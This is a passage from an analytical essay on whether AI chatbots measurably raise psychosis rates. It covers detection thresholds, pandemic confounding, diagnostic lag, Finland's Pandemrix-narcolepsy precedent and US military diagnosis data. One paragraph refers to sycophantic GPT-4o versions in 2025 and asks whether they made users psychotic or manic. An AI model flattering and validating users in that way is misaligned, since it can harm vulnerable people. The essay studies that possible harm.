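| 1.8% | 103.3 | 1.0 | 10.0 |
| 4% | 107.8 | −3.5 | 5.5 |

The choice among three assumptions, on which reasonable analysts could differ, could make an excess of 1 look almost five times as large or like a fall in psychosis. The larger excess still appears under all three, but its estimated size varies more than twofold.

### The pandemic and late diagnoses

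The COVID-19 pandemic makes it even harder to say what a normal recent year looks like. Quattrone, Spinazzola and colleagues (2023), in *The effect of the COVID-19 pandemic on the treated incidence*, compared the year before March 2020 with the year after in two London boroughs. First episodes of psychosis rose from 47.5 to 70.1 per 100,000, an increase of 46% after adjustment and 66% among people aged 20 to 24. *Impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on mental health and addictions-related visits* cites studies from Ontario in which hospital stays for psychosis rose by 9% among adults and 66% among adolescents. However, *Incidence rate and distinctive characteristics of first episode psychosis* found a fall at three Spanish programmes that could have been due to chance.

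If the pandemic was still raising Ontario's youth rate in 2023, the rate may have been due to fall. A drop of 10 cases per 100,000 as the pandemic's effects faded would offset a rise of 10 per 100,000 from chatbots, leaving the overall rate unchanged.

In England, The Independent reported, referrals for a suspected first episode of psychosis rose by more than 29% between April 2019 and April 2021. England has roughly 38 million people aged 14 to 65, the ages that its early-intervention teams mostly serve. If chatbots caused 10 extra first episodes a year per 100,000 of these people, there would be about 950 more patients every three months. Centre for Mental Health's *Early Intervention in Psychosis Services* (2026) reports that 3,216 people started treatment with these teams in the three months to May 2026, so 950 more would be a rise of nearly 30%. Health officials would surely notice that,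 as they noticed the increase during the pandemic, but they couldn't identify the cause from the count alone. If chatbots caused only 1 extra episode per 100,000, there would be about 95 more patients, a 3% rise that officials would probably miss.

Diagnosis also takes time, because people can have psychotic symptoms for months or years before a doctor recognizes them. Suppose chatbots suddenly start causing 10 extra cases per 100,000 a year among Ontario's young people, and a third of those people are diagnosed in the year they fall ill. The first year's records would show an excess of 3.3 per 100,000, well below the smallest detectable excess of 8. The other diagnoses would come over the following years, so a sudden harm would look like a gradual rise, much like the one Ontario already had. Emergency visits would rise sooner, but they include relapses and many people whom doctors later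 find not to be psychotic.

Even within Ontario, the rate depends heavily on which records are used. *Are We Underestimating the Incidence of Psychotic Disorder?* (Anderson, Norman and colleagues, 2018) reports 55.6 new cases of non-affective psychosis per 100,000 people a year in the province's health records, but only 12 to 13 in its early-intervention programmes. If publicity about "AI psychosis" persuaded family doctors to refer more patients to those programmes, the programmes' numbers could double while the province's total stayed the same. To count someone as a case in the health records, Anderson and colleagues required one hospital stay or two doctors' bills within 12 months. Under such a rule, the latest year is always incomplete, because some patients have had their first visit but not yet their second.

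### How Finland confirmed a rare vaccine harm

Researchers have used health records to settle a question like this before. In the autumn of 2009, Finland began vaccinating people against pandemic influenza with GlaxoSmithKline's Pandemrix. The next year, Finnish sleep specialists, including the neurologist Markku Partinen, were alarmed by how many children they saw with narcolepsy, a lifelong disorder that makes people fall asleep during the day and often lose muscle control when they laugh. In August 2010, Finland's public health institute recommended suspending the vaccine while researchers checked the records.

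Partinen and colleagues found 54 new cases of narcolepsy among children under 17 in 2010, or 5.3 per 100,000, compared with a yearly average of 0.31 from 2002 to 2009. A team led by Hanna Nohynek then studied children and teenagers aged 4 to 19, about three-quarters of whom had been vaccinated. The narcolepsy rate was 9.0 per 100,000 person-years after vaccination and 0.7 without it, a 13-fold difference. The team ended its main analysis in mid-August 2010, before news coverage could lead more parents to take vaccinated children to the doctor. It estimated one extra case for every 16,000 children vaccinated. Researchers in Sweden, Ireland and Britain also found an increased risk.

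One in 16,000 is about 6 per 100,000, which is less than the loose estimate for chatbots. Adding 6 cases per 100,000 to Ontario's youth psychosis rate of 99.7 would raise it by only 6%, too little to detect in a year of records. An increase of that size was obvious in Finland because childhood narcolepsy is so rare. Doctors would have expected about three cases in 2010, and they saw 54.

Each Finnish child also had a vaccination date, so researchers could sort every week of the child's life into before or after vaccination. Chatbot use has no comparable date, because a student may try ChatGPT for homework at 15, ignore it for a year, and start talking to it all night at 17. By then, the company may have changed the model several times. Health records don't include when people used a chatbot, how much they used it, or which version.

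The Finnish effect was so large that other explanations could not easily account for it. Vaccinated children may have seen doctors more often, but surely not often enough to produce a 13-fold difference. If chatbots added 10 cases per 100,000 to Ontario's youth rate, the risk would rise by a factor of only 1.1, and slightly more cannabis use or loneliness among the heaviest chatbot users could produce an increase that small. Reverse causation is also a much bigger concern with chatbots, because someone with early psychosis may well seek one out, whereas a child with undiagnosed narcolepsy had no particular reason to seek a flu vaccine.

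Chatbots could still have a very large effect on a few people. Suppose one young person in 1,000 talks to a chatbot through the night for weeks, and this makes psychosis 13 times as likely. If those people otherwise had an average risk, the rate among all young people would rise by 1.2%. Records could reveal a harm like that only if they also showed who the heavy users were.

### When almost everyone is a user

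A quarter of the Finnish children in Nohynek's study were unvaccinated, which gave her team a large comparison group. But young adults who never use chatbots are becoming rare, and they are probably unusual in other ways. Some may be too ill to use a phone, and others may belong to strict religious communities. Researchers could compare groups in which use grew at different speeds, rather than users with non-users.

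Suppose that chatbots cause 10 extra cases of psychosis a year per 100,000 users, and that the share of adults using them rises from 20% to 60% in one region and from 20% to 40% in another. Yearly cases should then rise by 4 per 100,000 adults in the first region and 2 in the second. The difference of 2 per 100,000 would be the evidence that chatbots caused the extra cases. But with five million adults in each region and the pooled rate from Jongsma and colleagues, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 1.5 per 100,000. Each region would need about 21 million adults for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. The regions would also have to be alike in everything else that affects psychosis, but places that take up new technology quickly tend to be younger and more urban.

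Young people use chatbots much more than older people do, but a simple comparison of their psychosis rates is not enough to show that chatbots cause harm. In Ontario, the youth rate rose for 26 years while rates among older adults were flat or falling, and that gap began to open before chatbots existed. Researchers would have to show that the gap started widening faster when chatbots spread, and that it widened most at the ages where use grew most.

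Government decisions occasionally create natural experiments. In the spring of 2023, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks after an order from the country's privacy regulator. Researchers could in principle compare Italian hospital visits in those weeks with visits in neighbouring countries. But few people used ChatGPT heavily that early, Italians could get around the block, and four weeks is too short for most cases to reach a diagnosis.

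Model changes may be more useful. People used the sycophantic versions of GPT-4o from late March to August 2025. If those versions made many people psychotic or manic, emergency visits for those conditions should have risen that spring and fallen in the autumn, mainly among the young. Hospital admissions for mania often rise in spring and summer, so researchers would need to compare the figures with the same months in earlier years. They could also check whether visits by people over 65, few of whom use chatbots heavily, followed the same pattern. The result would be harder to interpret if people took six months to reach a hospital, or if something else affected young people that summer. Unlike a health ministry, a company could rule out such coincidences by assigning models to users at random.

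### Records from 2024 to 2026

No published analysis of psychosis diagnoses or emergency visits from 2024 to 2026 seems to have tested for an effect of chatbots. Bergson and colleagues had records up to April 2026 but did not report whether psychosis overall had become more common at Vanderbilt. England's quarterly numbers are recent enough but do not measure chatbot use.

The US armed forces have published rates for the whole period in which GPT-4o spread, though without looking at chatbots. *Diagnoses of Mental Health Disorders Among U.S. Active Component Service Members, 2021–2025* (2026) gives these numbers of new diagnoses per 100,000 person-years:

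| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schizophrenia | 23 | 23 | 23 | 22 | 20 |
| Other psychoses | 62 | 62 | 59 | 53 | 49 |
| Bipolar disorder | 135 | 149 | 140 | 123 | 102 |

All three rates were lower in 2025 than in 2023. If chatbots had added 10 cases per 100,000 to the "other psychoses" in 2025, the rate without those cases would have been 39, a third lower than in 2023. A fall that steep is possible but not very likely, so these figures are weak evidence against an excess that large among service members. They can't rule out an excess of 1 per 100,000.

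The military figures are also a poor guide to the general population, because the military screens recruits for mental illness and tests them for drugs, and soldiers may hide symptoms to protect their careers. Diagnoses of personality and substance-related disorders also fell over the same years, so a broader change, such as in who enlists or how military doctors record diagnoses, may have lowered all of these rates and hidden a small rise in psychosis.
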